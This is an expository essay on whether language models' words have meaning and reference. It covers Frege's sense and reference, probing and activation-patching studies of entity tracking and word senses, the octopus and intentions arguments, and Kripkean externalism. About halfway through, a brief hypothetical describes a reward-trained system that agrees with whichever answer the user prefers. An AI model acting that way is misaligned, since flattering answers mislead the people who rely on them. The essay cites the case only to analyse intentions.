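# What language models represent as meaning and reference when following instructions

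## Sense, reference and how researchers look inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. People use these models by typing instructions in ordinary language, such as "translate this letter" or "find the bug in this program." To be useful, the output has to depend on what the words in the instruction stand for. Philosophers of language have long asked how words come to stand for things, and they now disagree about whether a model's words, or the internal states behind them, stand for anything. Machine-learning researchers have developed ways to examine and alter the numbers a model computes between input and output, and some of their experiments are relevant to this disagreement.

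One short instruction raises most of the issues:

> Box A holds the key. Box B is empty. Move the key from Box A to Box B, then give the French word for what is in it.

The natural answer is "clé", and a model has to get four things right to produce it. First, it has to identify which box "it" refers to, presumably Box B. This is a matter of reference, the relation between an expression and the thing it stands for, which philosophers call its referent. Second, the model has to place the key in Box B, although no sentence states this and it follows only from the opening description together with the move. Third, it has to treat a reworded request, such as "Transfer the contents of Box A to Box B and name them in French", as the same request, though the two share few words. Fourth, it has to respond to "give the French word" with "clé" instead of "key" or a remark about boxes. A model could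 do any one of these and fail at the rest, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

### Frege's distinction

The German logician Gottlob Frege gave the problem its classic form in an 1892 essay. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus. If an expression's meaning were simply its referent, "the morning star is the evening star" would mean the same as "the morning star is the morning star". But the second sentence is trivial, while the first is an astronomical finding. In *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kennington (2026) concludes that Venus is the referent of both phrases but the meaning of neither. The phrases differ in what Frege called sense, the way an expression presents its referent.

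Frege had first tried to do without sense. In an 1879 book, he took an identity sentence "a = b" to be about the names themselves, saying that "a" and "b" have the same content. Speaks (2005), in *Frege's theory of sense*, explains why Frege gave this up. Which sign goes with which thing is arbitrary, so on the early view the sentence would only tell us about our own labelling habits. But a person who learns that the morning star is the evening star learns something about the sky. Speaks also gives a general test, on which two sentences differ in cognitive significance if a rational person who understands both could take some attitude to one, such as believing it, without taking it to the other. "The key is the key" and "the key is what is in Box B" differ by this test, since someone who missed the move could accept the first and doubt the second.

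Frege first used sense to explain how "a = b" can be informative. He also needed it to fix the referent. Two expressions with the same sense always have the same referent, though expressions can share a referent and differ in sense. "What is in Box A" works somewhat like a procedure: go to Box A and take whatever is there. Once the key has gone, the procedure finds nothing, but the phrase is still intelligible. (Strictly, the present tense brings in a time, so the phrase has a different sense before and after the move.) Frege accepted that an expression can have a sense and no referent. His example was "the least rapidly convergent series", since mathematicians can find a slower one for any such series. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, notes that the philosopher Gareth Evans thought a sense without a referent impossible.

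Frege also needed sense to be something that speakers can share. He compared the referent to the Moon seen through a telescope, the sense to the image inside the telescope, and the ideas a word calls up in one person's mind to the image on an observer's retina. The image inside the telescope is one-sided, because it depends on where the telescope stands, but several observers can use it. Each retinal image is private. If thoughts were private in that way, he argued, two people could never contradict each other. They would be like two men disputing whether a hundred-mark note is genuine when each means the note in his own pocket.

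Schüle claims that a language model's encoding of language is not private, which invites comparison with the image in Frege's telescope analogy. Anyone with access can inspect a trained model's encoding, and he expects models trained on similar data by similar methods to end up with similar encodings. This meets at most one of Frege's three requirements, because an encoding can be open to everyone's inspection without presenting an object to anyone. Schüle also concedes that Frege described sense but never defined it, so experimenters have no single property to look for. They can test for the separate jobs of sense and for how a model handles opaque contexts, which are sentence frames such as "Lois believes that ..." where swapping two names for the same thing can change the truth value.

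Frege also separated the sense of a sentence from its force, which is what a speaker does with that sense, such as asserting it, asking it or commanding it. Speaks illustrates this with "You are doing the reading for this course" and "Do the reading for this course!", which on Frege's view share a sense but differ in force. The same is true of "You are moving the key to Box B" and "Move the key to Box B". So a model could get the sense of an instruction right and still treat it as a sentence to continue or comment on.

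### Words, speakers and internal states

"Meaning" covers at least three things in this debate. One is the meaning a word has in a language: English speakers use "key" for a thing that opens locks, and also for part of a piano. Another is what a speaker means on an occasion, which can go beyond the words or depart from them. In Kennington's example, somebody shouts "What are you doing?!?" at a person hammering nails into an expensive coffee table. The shouter also wants to know why the person is doing it, and is making clear that they should not be. Linguists assign word and sentence meaning to semantics, and the contribution of the speaker and the occasion to pragmatics. Suppose the user who typed the box instruction meant Box A by "it" and wanted to check that the model would report an empty box. "Clé" would then fit the most natural reading of the English but not what the user meant.

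The third thing is the content of an internal state, which is what the state is about and how the state represents it as being. This content determines when the state is correct. If some pattern of numbers inside a model has the content that the key is in Box B, the pattern is correct after the key is moved there and would have been incorrect before. Output can be meaningful without any internal state having content. A phrasebook, for example, contains the French word "clé" but has no internal states about keys. A model might also have an accurate internal record of where the key is and print the wrong French noun. An argument that a model's sentences are meaningful therefore doesn't settle whether anything inside the model has content, and the reverse is also true.

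The word "representation" adds to the confusion. In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) point out that machine-learning papers often use it for any pattern of activity. Philosophers reserve it for an internal state that carries information about something, that the system uses because of that information, and that can be wrong.

### From text to answer

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. The model then assigns each token a vector, which is a long list of numbers. We can interpret a vector only by its position relative to other vectors. Tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to have vectors that are close together.

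These vectors then pass through a series of processing stages called layers. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, whose main mechanism is attention. At each layer, for each token, attention computes a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, with more weight on relevant ones. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can bring information from "class" to the position of "it". Attention also lets a model treat "play" differently in "the children play" and "theatrical play", an example from Schüle. In models that generate text, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The vector at "Box A holds the key" therefore cannot reflect the move, which comes two sentences later. Anything the model computes about the key's final place must be at a later position.

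The vector that a model computes for a token at a given layer is an activation. A layer does not start afresh, because it adds its output to a running vector at each token position, and researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It selects a token, appends it to the text and repeats the whole computation. In this way it assigns a probability to any sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ by multiplying the probability of each one given those before it:

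$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Developers train a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes text, in two stages. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a corpus that often contains trillions of words, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given the box text, it might well add a sentence about Box C. The second stage starts with instruction tuning, which is further training on prompts paired with suitable responses. Developers usually follow it with a round of training that uses people's rankings of competing responses. Millière and Buckner call both steps posttraining.

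Language models have some abilities before any posttraining. In Schüle's example, a model trained only to predict the next token can continue "translate to French sea otter" with "loutre de mer". He infers that later training mainly steers the output and leaves the model's semantic capabilities largely unchanged, citing early GPT models that already showed similar abilities. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière take the opposite view. They think posttraining matters a good deal because it can give internal states a connection to the world that next-token prediction alone may not supply.

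### Finding out where the model places the key

The simplest way to find out is a behavioural test, in which researchers vary the text and look at the answers. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) used a test that Kim and Schuster had devised a year earlier. The model reads a description of what seven boxes contain, then one to twelve operations that change the contents, and has to state what each box holds. The study groups its results by how many operations affected the box in question. When none did, the model can answer correctly by copying the opening description, so a correct answer is not evidence that it keeps track of changes.

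The running example has a flaw of the same kind. A model that ignores the move and takes "it" to be Box A will also answer "clé", having made two mistakes that cancel out. Putting a coin in Box A beside the key separates the possibilities:

| "It" picks out | The move counts | Answer to the original | Answer with a coin also in Box A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box B | yes | clé | clé |
| Box A | yes | nothing | pièce |
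| Box B | no | nothing | nothing |
| Box A | no | clé | clé and pièce |

A model could still pass the improved version by translating whatever noun follows "Move". Moving the key back again before asking would rule out this shortcut. Behavioural testing excludes such shortcuts one by one, and if the model keeps passing, the remaining ones become implausible. But these tests cannot show where in the model the key's location is represented, or whether any state corresponds to it.

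Researchers use probes for that, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from activations. In the running example, a researcher would write many texts of the same form with different objects and moves, record the activation at a chosen token and layer, and train the probe to predict which box holds the key. If the probe also succeeds on texts it wasn't trained on, the activation carries information about the key's location.

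A probe's success should be judged against a baseline. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) probed two older models, BART and T5, on transcripts of a text-based game. In their opening example, which is similar to the one here, a chest that held only a key is empty after "You pick up the key", though no sentence says so. From T5's activations, the probe recovered every fact about an entity (a person, object or place that a text mentions) in 96.9% of cases, but always guessing an entity's most frequent final state, with no language model, scores 81.8%. The evidence is stronger on a stricter measure, recovery of the complete state of the game. The probe achieved this 53.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the same guessing method and 11.3% for a probe on an untrained network.

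Probes can also distinguish between ways a model might hold the information. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used the seven-box task with texts that end in a prompt such as "Box 1 contains the". They probed CodeLlama-13B, a mid-sized open model, at that last token. Accuracy at identifying which box each mentioned object was in stayed below 0.3, where chance is about 0.12. Probes for whether an object was in the box named in the prompt reached nearly 0.9, where chance is about 0.5. So when answering, this model had the contents of the relevant box available but apparently no full inventory of the boxes, at least in a form that a simple classifier could read.

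A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Tang and colleagues found a clear case. In a sentence like "Remove the jar from Box 2", their probes could detect that the jar had been removed at both "jar" and "2". When they erased this signal at "jar" in the earlier layers, the model went back to listing the jar among the box's contents. Erasing it at "2" had no such effect, even though the probes were somewhat more accurate there.

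Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. The researcher runs the model on two texts, replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from the other, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Li and colleagues did this with descriptions of beakers of coloured liquid, where one text ended by draining the first beaker and the other by draining the second. BART and T5 encode the whole text in both directions before generating any output, so the encoding of a beaker's opening description can reflect what later happens to that beaker. The researchers took the encoding of the first text and replaced the part for the second beaker's description with the same part from the other run. The combined encoding matched no actual text, but it should represent a situation in which both beakers are empty. T5 then produced instructions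 compatible with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% from the original encodings. The result is far from perfect, but it would be hard to explain if those activations had nothing to do with what the beakers contained.

In the key example, one run would use the original text and the other would replace the move with "Leave the key in Box A". Both would end with "The key is in Box", so the first should continue with "B" and the second with "A". If copying an activation from the second run into the first changes "B" to "A", that activation affects the answer. It might not represent the key's location, though, because an activation near the end of the text might just carry the letter "A" for output. A stronger experiment would patch the activation at a token in the sentence about the move, before any question, and then try different questions. If the same patch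 also made the model continue "Box B contains" with "nothing", location would be the better explanation. Philosophers debating what such states are about have also raised deeper limits of probes and patches.

### The positions in dispute

Millière and Buckner survey most of the positions on whether a language model's words have meaning and refer to things. Sceptics such as Bender and Koller hold that training on text alone never connects words with things, so a model's outputs have only the meaning readers bring to them. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that names refer through a history of use that goes back to the things named, and that a model may be part of that history as much as an ill-informed human speaker is. Lederman and Mahowald regard models as a cultural technology whose outputs get their meaning from the human writing they draw on. Piantadosi and Hill hold that meaning lies largely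 in how concepts relate to one another, which text records in rich detail. Mollo and Millière argue that a model's internal states can have content about the world when training has selected them for carrying information about it. Cappelen and Dever think we can ascribe beliefs and intentions to a model based on what it does, such as answering a question, without looking inside it.

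## The case that model outputs mean nothing

In the best-known argument for this view, *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the purposes people have in saying things. They write it as $M \subseteq E \times I$, a set of pairs $(e, i)$ of an expression $e$ and an intent $i$ that $e$ can evoke. Understanding an expression means working out $i$ from $e$. An intent is always about something outside language. For example, a person who says "Open the window!" wants something to happen to a window. An intent can also be about an imagined world, so the box instruction has a meaning on this definition even if there are no boxes.

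A second relation pairs expressions with their conventional meanings, the part of meaning that stays the same from one use to the next. A speaker chooses an expression whose conventional meaning suits the intent, and the listener guesses the intent from that meaning and what they know about the situation. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on form (the observable side of language, such as marks, bytes or sounds) cannot learn either relation, because both connect form to something missing from the training data.

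Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the things they talk about, but it is good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk well, since the replies only have to be coherent. But when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it, the octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it repeats something B used to say, such as "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail if A were being chased by a bear and asked how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks.

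Bender and Koller also consider the programming language Java, where nobody needs to guess at intentions because a program's meaning is a function from its inputs to its outputs. Suppose a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub but never sees a program run. It would be unfair to ask this model what a program outputs, because the training data leaves out what the model would need to answer. Bender and Koller say this unfairness is their point. They accept that real code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input. A learner that could interpret those tests would have partial grounding, meaning some connection between the code and what it is about.

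Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings. They exempt systems that also train on data with information about meaning, such as reading-comprehension questions. Chatbots may well be partly exempt because of their posttraining. It's hard to say how much, since people's rankings of responses show what the raters liked and give only indirect information about what the words stand for.

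In 2020, Bender and Koller's prediction that the octopus could not help A with the bear looked safe. When they gave A's emergency to GPT-2, a model of the time, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" The prediction looks much less safe now. Millière and Buckner report that leading models reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. They also report that models produce text found nowhere in their training data, whereas Bender and Koller had argued that the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many responses. The thesis is still compatible with these findings. Bender and Koller claim only that the octopus would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", and they accept in advance that if a model trained on form alone came to translate accurately, this would show that translation needs no understanding. On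 that reasoning, a correct translation such as "clé" is not evidence against them, but hardly any other behaviour could be either, so the thesis has to rest on their definition of meaning and on what the training data contains.

### Two premises about intentions

The octopus fails because it has had no contact with ropes and coconuts. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reach a stronger conclusion without relying on contact. They argue that an output has a literal meaning only if its producer has certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. They conclude that the outputs have no literal meaning, however fluent they are.

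Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue for the first premise from cases where the same words can have several meanings. Sita sees something in a window, thinks it is the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If they are right, her intention fixed what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had every reason to choose the other reading.

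Pronouns and comparisons work similarly. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", most readers take "she" to be Maya, but they switch to Sita on learning that Sita can't see far without her red glasses. If Malik is five years old and 130 cm tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false if the speaker is comparing him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that only the speaker's intention can settle what the sentence means in each case, so nothing settles it when the sentence comes from a model without intentions.

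Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that without intentions, a model can't meaningfully use even a seemingly unambiguous sentence such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain". Marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves, and the conventions that give them meaning are arbitrary, so any string could belong to endlessly many possible languages. Something has to tie a particular use to one set of conventions, and they hold that the speaker's intention does this. For example, "boot" can mean the luggage space of a car in Britain but means footwear in Canada, so the meaning of "There is something in the boot" depends on which variety of English the speaker is using. They don't claim that intention is enough, since a speaker can't use "boot" for part of a car when talking to Canadians in Toronto if she has no reason to expect them to understand.

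Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the intentions and beliefs they require can be implicit, in reply to the natural objection that children talk perfectly well without thinking about conventions. An implicit belief, as they use the term, consists of internal units that correspond to the entities in some system and vary systematically with those entities' properties. An implicit intention is a connection from such internal states to behaviour. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. If a thought containing the animal concept leads her to say "bat", she intends the animal, whether or not she could explain this.

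They give three main reasons for denying that models have even implicit attitudes:

- Tokenisation discards information about meaning. A common method builds its vocabulary by merging characters that often occur together, so the resulting tokens need not line up with words or with the meaningful parts of words. Each token gets a single vector, and "bat" therefore has the same one for the animal and the equipment.
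- Models train to predict tokens. If they have implicit beliefs at all, these are about which tokens go with which, and their only implicit intention is to predict the next one.
- The software chooses each token partly at random, to a degree that engineers set with a number called the temperature. A person giving directions to New York University can word them in several ways, but all of these express the same directions. The tokens a model might choose have no content in common, and because each choice constrains the next, one question can get contradictory answers on different occasions.

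Hattiangadi and Schoubye still have to explain why the outputs seem meaningful and why people learn from them. Suppose an ant crawling over sand leaves a trail that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window". A reader will take it as a sentence and think of either the animal or the sports equipment, but would agree on reflection that the trail says nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what the reader finds in the trail "ersatz meaning", which readers assign by pretending that a competent speaker produced the marks. This pretence is often useful. When someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it answers that a bat can, the reader takes "bat" to mean the animal because only that reading is relevant and likely to be informative.

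This explains why the reader chooses that interpretation, but not why the sentence, read that way, is so often true. Ants crawling in sand don't regularly trace true answers to people's questions. Something about the model and its training must explain the difference, and that might also be a reason to think the output has a meaning of its own.

### What happens to "bat" after the first layer

The single-vector claim is true of the input, but attention then adds context, so the activation at "bat" after "the cricketer swung his" can differ from the one after "the cave sheltered a". The question is whether this difference corresponds to the word's sense and affects what the model does.

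Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, examined three models without instruction tuning, from the small GPT-2 to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They collected words that each have unrelated meanings, such as "bank" and "palm", and placed each word in two sentences that call for different senses. After checks, between 156 and 167 pairs remained for each model. At every layer, they measured the cosine distance between the word's two activations, which is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

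They also used activation patching to swap the word's activations between sentences, using 66 to 86 pairs of sentences with matching structures for each model. They then checked how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched the sentence that supplied the activation.

| Model | Distance, early layers | Middle | Late | Match after swap, early layers | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
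| GPT-2 Small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 34% | 79% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 28% | 73% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 23% | 66% | 95% |

(The distances are means for GPT-2 and medians for the other two. The matches are for swaps in one direction, and the other direction gave similar figures.)

In all three models the two uses of a word are furthest apart in the middle layers and then move partly back together. Scott and colleagues emphasise the late layers, where a swap brings over almost the whole prediction even though the activations have become more alike. I would put less weight on that figure were it not for the middle layers, since

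 a swap so close to the output is almost bound to carry the prediction with it. In the middle layers a good deal of processing is still to come, and there the swap already moves two thirds or more of the likeliest tokens. So the models compute different states for the same word in different contexts, and those states affect what comes next.

It is less certain that the states differ because of the word's sense. These models process text from left to right, and in one of the sentences, "The bank of the river was muddy", nothing before "bank" indicates a river. Some of the measured distance must therefore come from other differences between the sentences. Scott and colleagues also compared reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama's middle layers, the distance for "cat" and similar words was 0.22, compared with 0.55 for the ambiguous words.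 But the reordered sentences share all their words, unlike the ambiguous pairs, which share few. A fairer comparison would use a word with the same sense in two unrelated sentences.

The Word-in-Context task makes that comparison by asking whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. According to the *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026), Liu and colleagues used it in 2024 to examine the 32 layers of Llama-2 and found that information about word meaning peaked around layers 6 to 8. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break an activation down into a small number of active features. These features distinguished the meanings of ambiguous words better from around the sixth layer onward, and attention contributed most to the separation.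 Together, the studies make it hard to maintain that a model's internal state is the same whichever kind of "bat" the text is about.

The point about word boundaries is weak for a similar reason. Speech isn't divided into units of meaning either. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, observe that the same stream of sound can be "I want a racket" or "I want to rack it", so listeners have to infer where words begin and end. The lack of word boundaries in the input doesn't show that later processing fails to recover them.

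### From the training objective to what a model can do

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second reason infers what a model can have beliefs about from what it is trained to do. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy. The fallacy is to conclude that a model only predicts tokens, and so can't do anything more sophisticated, because pretraining reduces its errors in predicting the next token. Millière and Buckner object that this overlooks posttraining, which optimises the model for other things, and treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of the system.

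The first charge only partly fits Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who discuss fine-tuning and human feedback but regard them as more training of the same kind. The second fits better. A model predicts the next word after "The keys to the cabinet" better if it registers that "keys" is plural and ignores "cabinet". Millière and Buckner cite work showing that models hold information about grammatical number in their activations, and that erasing it makes them worse at verb agreement. Grammatical number is not part of the training objective, but models developed states that carry it because it helps with prediction. They could develop states that carry a key's location for the same reason.

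None of this shows that such states develop. Millière and Buckner accept that the training objective and data plausibly limit what a model can learn, but they argue that researchers usually have to examine the trained model to find out whether it has developed such states.

The argument from random choice can't show by itself that model outputs mean nothing. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, and it would be odd if "clé" were meaningless at a temperature of 0.7 but possibly meaningful at zero. Randomness in the last step is also weak evidence about the states that set the probabilities. If nearly all the probability is on "clé", the random draw will rarely change the output.

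Stone and Stojnić offer a better defence of the second premise, although they reject the overall conclusion. Posttraining typically uses a reward model, which scores responses by how well human raters would like them. Nothing guarantees that it will consistently give higher scores to responses that convey a particular proposition. They imagine a user who asks whether P or Q is right and adds "I think it's P." A flattering system might answer "Yes, it's P" when P is right and "Yes, it's Q" when Q is right, because the reward model gives higher scores to the word "yes" whatever it conveys. Forming an intention also normally commits an agent to an outcome, and it isn't clear that maximising a score does.

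This counts against intentions in a demanding sense, where the speaker aims to change a listener's mind by getting the listener to recognise that aim. Hattiangadi and Schoubye lowered the requirement so that children could meet it. They require only internal units that vary with the things they correspond to and that drive behaviour. Researchers can look for such units, and Li and colleagues found something at least close to them in their patching experiment with the beakers. The second premise is therefore partly an empirical claim, and the facts about tokens, training and temperature don't establish it.

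### What remains of the argument

The first premise doesn't depend on any of these findings, and Stone and Stojnić reject it directly. In one of their cases, a doctor means to text his child but sends "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a nurse, who then tests a patient. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions, although the doctor didn't intend this. They also point to slips of the tongue, as when a speaker who wants to say "tennis racket" says "tennis bat" and so uses the word "bat" without intending to. In their view, an output is meaningful if it uses conventional forms with the right kind of history, whatever its producer has in mind.

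These cases show that what words mean can differ from what the speaker intended. They are less convincing as evidence that words can have meaning with no intention behind them, since the doctor was trying to tell somebody something in English. Sita's bat supports the opposite intuition, and a reader who shares both intuitions will probably conclude that intentions only sometimes decide between conventional meanings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye need a stronger claim, that every meaningful use depends on the producer's intentions. They also set aside outputs that take their interpretation from the user's prompt, although models following instructions usually produce outputs of this kind. The person who typed the box instruction had a particular kind of key in mind, and the answer "clé" responds to that request, even though the French word can also mean a spanner.

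Other philosophers reply that a word's history of use, or its role in reasoning, can give it meaning without such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a word's reference requires an intention to defer to earlier users, and that a pattern of inference has no content unless its sentences already have content.

As for the second premise, a model needs more than the ability to separate the senses of "bat" to grasp what the word means. The octopus could notice that "bat" sometimes appears near "cave" and sometimes near "cricket", and keep two records without knowing what either kind of bat is. An internal state can distinguish two uses of a word and still be only about patterns in text.

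Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that the people who wrote the training data spoke English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings, and that the text had exactly the same statistics. Training would then produce the same weights and outputs. They conclude that a model responds to statistical stand-ins for meaning and never to meaning itself.

People write what they do partly because of what their words mean. If "key" meant a spoon, few people would write about turning one in a lock, so the world of English* would have to differ from ours in ways that happened to leave every sentence unchanged. A similar test could be run on a person. If every signal reaching the brain stayed the same while the causes of those signals changed, the brain would develop in the same way. Most philosophers would not infer that the person's thoughts are about nothing. They might say that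 the thoughts are about whatever causes the signals. The sceptic then has to explain why text cannot connect a model to things in that way when eyes and ears can connect a person to them.

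## The case that a model's words refer as ours do

Externalists about reference hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as where the word came from, and that the speaker may know nothing about those facts. They think text already connects people to things they have never encountered, which is how we can talk about Aristotle without having met him, and that it could connect a model to things in the same way. Philosophers developed this view for human speakers in the 1970s, and several have since applied it to language models.

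### How a name reaches its bearer

According to the older view, which Saul Kripke attributed to Frege and Bertrand Russell, a name refers to whatever best fits the description that speakers associate with it. "Aristotle" refers to whoever best fits a description that might include having taught Alexander the Great. A speaker therefore needs information that singles out the referent. Bender and Koller's octopus can't tell a coconut from anything else, so it would not meet this requirement.

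Kripke objected that people often refer to things despite ignorance and error. Koch (2025) gives a similar example in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*. Martha has lived far from the news for years and has never heard of Barack Obama. Then a conspiracy theorist tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. Martha can now ask who Obama is or whether he is still alive, and her questions are about Obama, even though the only thing she has heard about him is false.

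In Kripke's alternative, somebody first names a thing by pointing to it or describing it. Other people pick up the name and pass it on. A man who hears about Richard Feynman in a marketplace may be unable to tell him from another physicist, but he still refers to Feynman if the chain of uses leads back to Feynman. Kripke called this a picture and did not claim to give exact conditions for reference.

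Hilary Putnam argued for a similar view of words for kinds of things. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she has said something false. So her word "beech" refers to beeches, even though nothing she knows distinguishes them from elms. Putnam thought this was partly because such speakers defer to experts.

He also imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets have the same beliefs about what they call "water". The word still refers to H₂O here and to XYZ there, because each community has used it for the liquid on its own planet.

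Twin Earth is a milder version of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's English* case, since writers on the two planets could have produced the same texts before they knew any chemistry. An externalist would accept that training on either planet's texts gives a model the same weights, but would still say that "water" refers to different liquids in the two models' outputs, because the texts have different histories.

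### Luke, the ants and Peano

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) compare three ways a sentence might be produced. In the first, ants crawling through sand leave a trail that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. In the third, a language model produces a similar sentence. The ants' trail has no meaning, while Luke's message is meaningful but false, because Kurt Gödel proved this.

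Everything Luke knows about Peano comes from a one-sentence article: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." That information fits Gödel, so if a name referred to whatever fits the speaker's information, Luke would be talking about Gödel and his message would be true. His message is false because his community's use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. Luke does have some true beliefs about Peano, such as that people around Luke call him "Peano". But this belief picks out Peano only through other people's use of the name, so it depends on the history that externalists appeal to.

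Suppose a model trains on the sentence Luke read. A sceptic says that the model has received only form, and that form doesn't determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people had already used these forms to refer to things, and that this history can fix what the model's words refer to, whether or not the model has access to that history. They ask only whether the model's words have referents, whereas Bender and Koller asked whether a system could learn how form relates to meaning. Luke's word "Peano" has a referent even though he has learned almost nothing about Peano.

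The remaining question, which Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to settle, is whether a model belongs to the community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. They think the fairly ordinary way current models converse counts in favour of membership. Membership might also require drawing the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", but connections between words are what a model is best placed to learn from text. Because their training data is so varied, models may belong to many communities at once, which could leave some of their words without a definite referent. Mandelkern and Linzen think the same is true of people to a lesser degree.

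They end with the example of Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen for contact. He learns to use it well and writes things like "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. The case shows that isolation from the world doesn't have to prevent reference. But Izzy is a human who presumably wants to get out, so anyone who thinks membership in a linguistic community requires desires and intentions can include Izzy and still exclude a model.

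### An aardvark called Napoleon

Kripke himself thought that passing on a name takes an intention. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" must intend to use it for the same person the speaker did. If they instead give the name to a pet aardvark, they start a new chain of use. A model without intentions seems unable to meet this condition, however many texts about Napoleon it has processed.

Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the condition can't be very demanding. It can't require an intention to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, because Luke would then refer to Gödel. It also can't require conscious thoughts about one's speech community, because children refer without them. The remaining candidate is an implicit intention to use words as the community does, and they leave open whether models have it.

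Koch tries to explain how a model can borrow a name without intending to use it as earlier users did. He assumes that models have no mental states, and he distinguishes first picking up a name from using it later. People mostly use names automatically, so he thinks later uses require only that the speaker doesn't intend to use the name differently. A model without intentions meets this condition trivially. But when a speaker first picks up a name, something has to ensure that they will use it as earlier users did. In people, an intention can do this. Koch argues that in a model the design does it, because developers build models to use words as the training texts use them. He thinks this design also rules out cases like the aardvark, which Kripke's condition was meant to exclude.

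Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "I have an aardvark named Napoleon. What should I feed Napoleon?" A competent model will use the name for the aardvark. Koch can say that the model has borrowed this use from the user, since he allows that a chatbot could inherit a name's reference from a message for the length of that chat. But then two chains lead to the same name in the same model, and something has to determine which one a particular output continues. The model's general design can't determine this alone, because it is the same in both cases.

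Other philosophers deny that every speaker needs the intention. Emma Borg allows that intentions may have been necessary to set up a convention, but argues that people can follow it afterwards without forming them each time. This fits semantic deference, the idea that a speaker's word means whatever the community has settled that it means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that deferring itself takes an intention. They are right if deferring is something a speaker does, like handing a question to an expert. If deferring only means that the speaker has no say in what the word means, it is less clear why an intention should be necessary.

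In *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025), Jessica Pepp also argues that a model's words can refer without intentions, starting from Kripke's and Keith Donnellan's criticisms of description theories. In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp distinguishes two sources of meaning. On a "subjectivist" account, words get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces them. On a "consumerist" account, they get it from the language, whatever the user has in mind. Pepp thinks that human language has both kinds of meaning and a model's output only the second. On the consumerist account, a model can borrow reference without intentions, because using a word of the language is enough. The account still needs to explain what makes an output a use of the emperor's name instead of the aardvark's, though the surrounding text may settle that.

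### Two criticisms of Koch

Koch's argument depends on the claim that models apply words "in just the same way" as their training texts do. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, doubts this. Models build vectors from the statistics of a corpus, and nobody has shown that people learn words that way. People also do things with words that a model may be unable to do. For example, somebody who can see a red beach ball can describe it as red. The training data may also include records of people apologizing and giving warnings, and Koch doesn't claim that models can do either.

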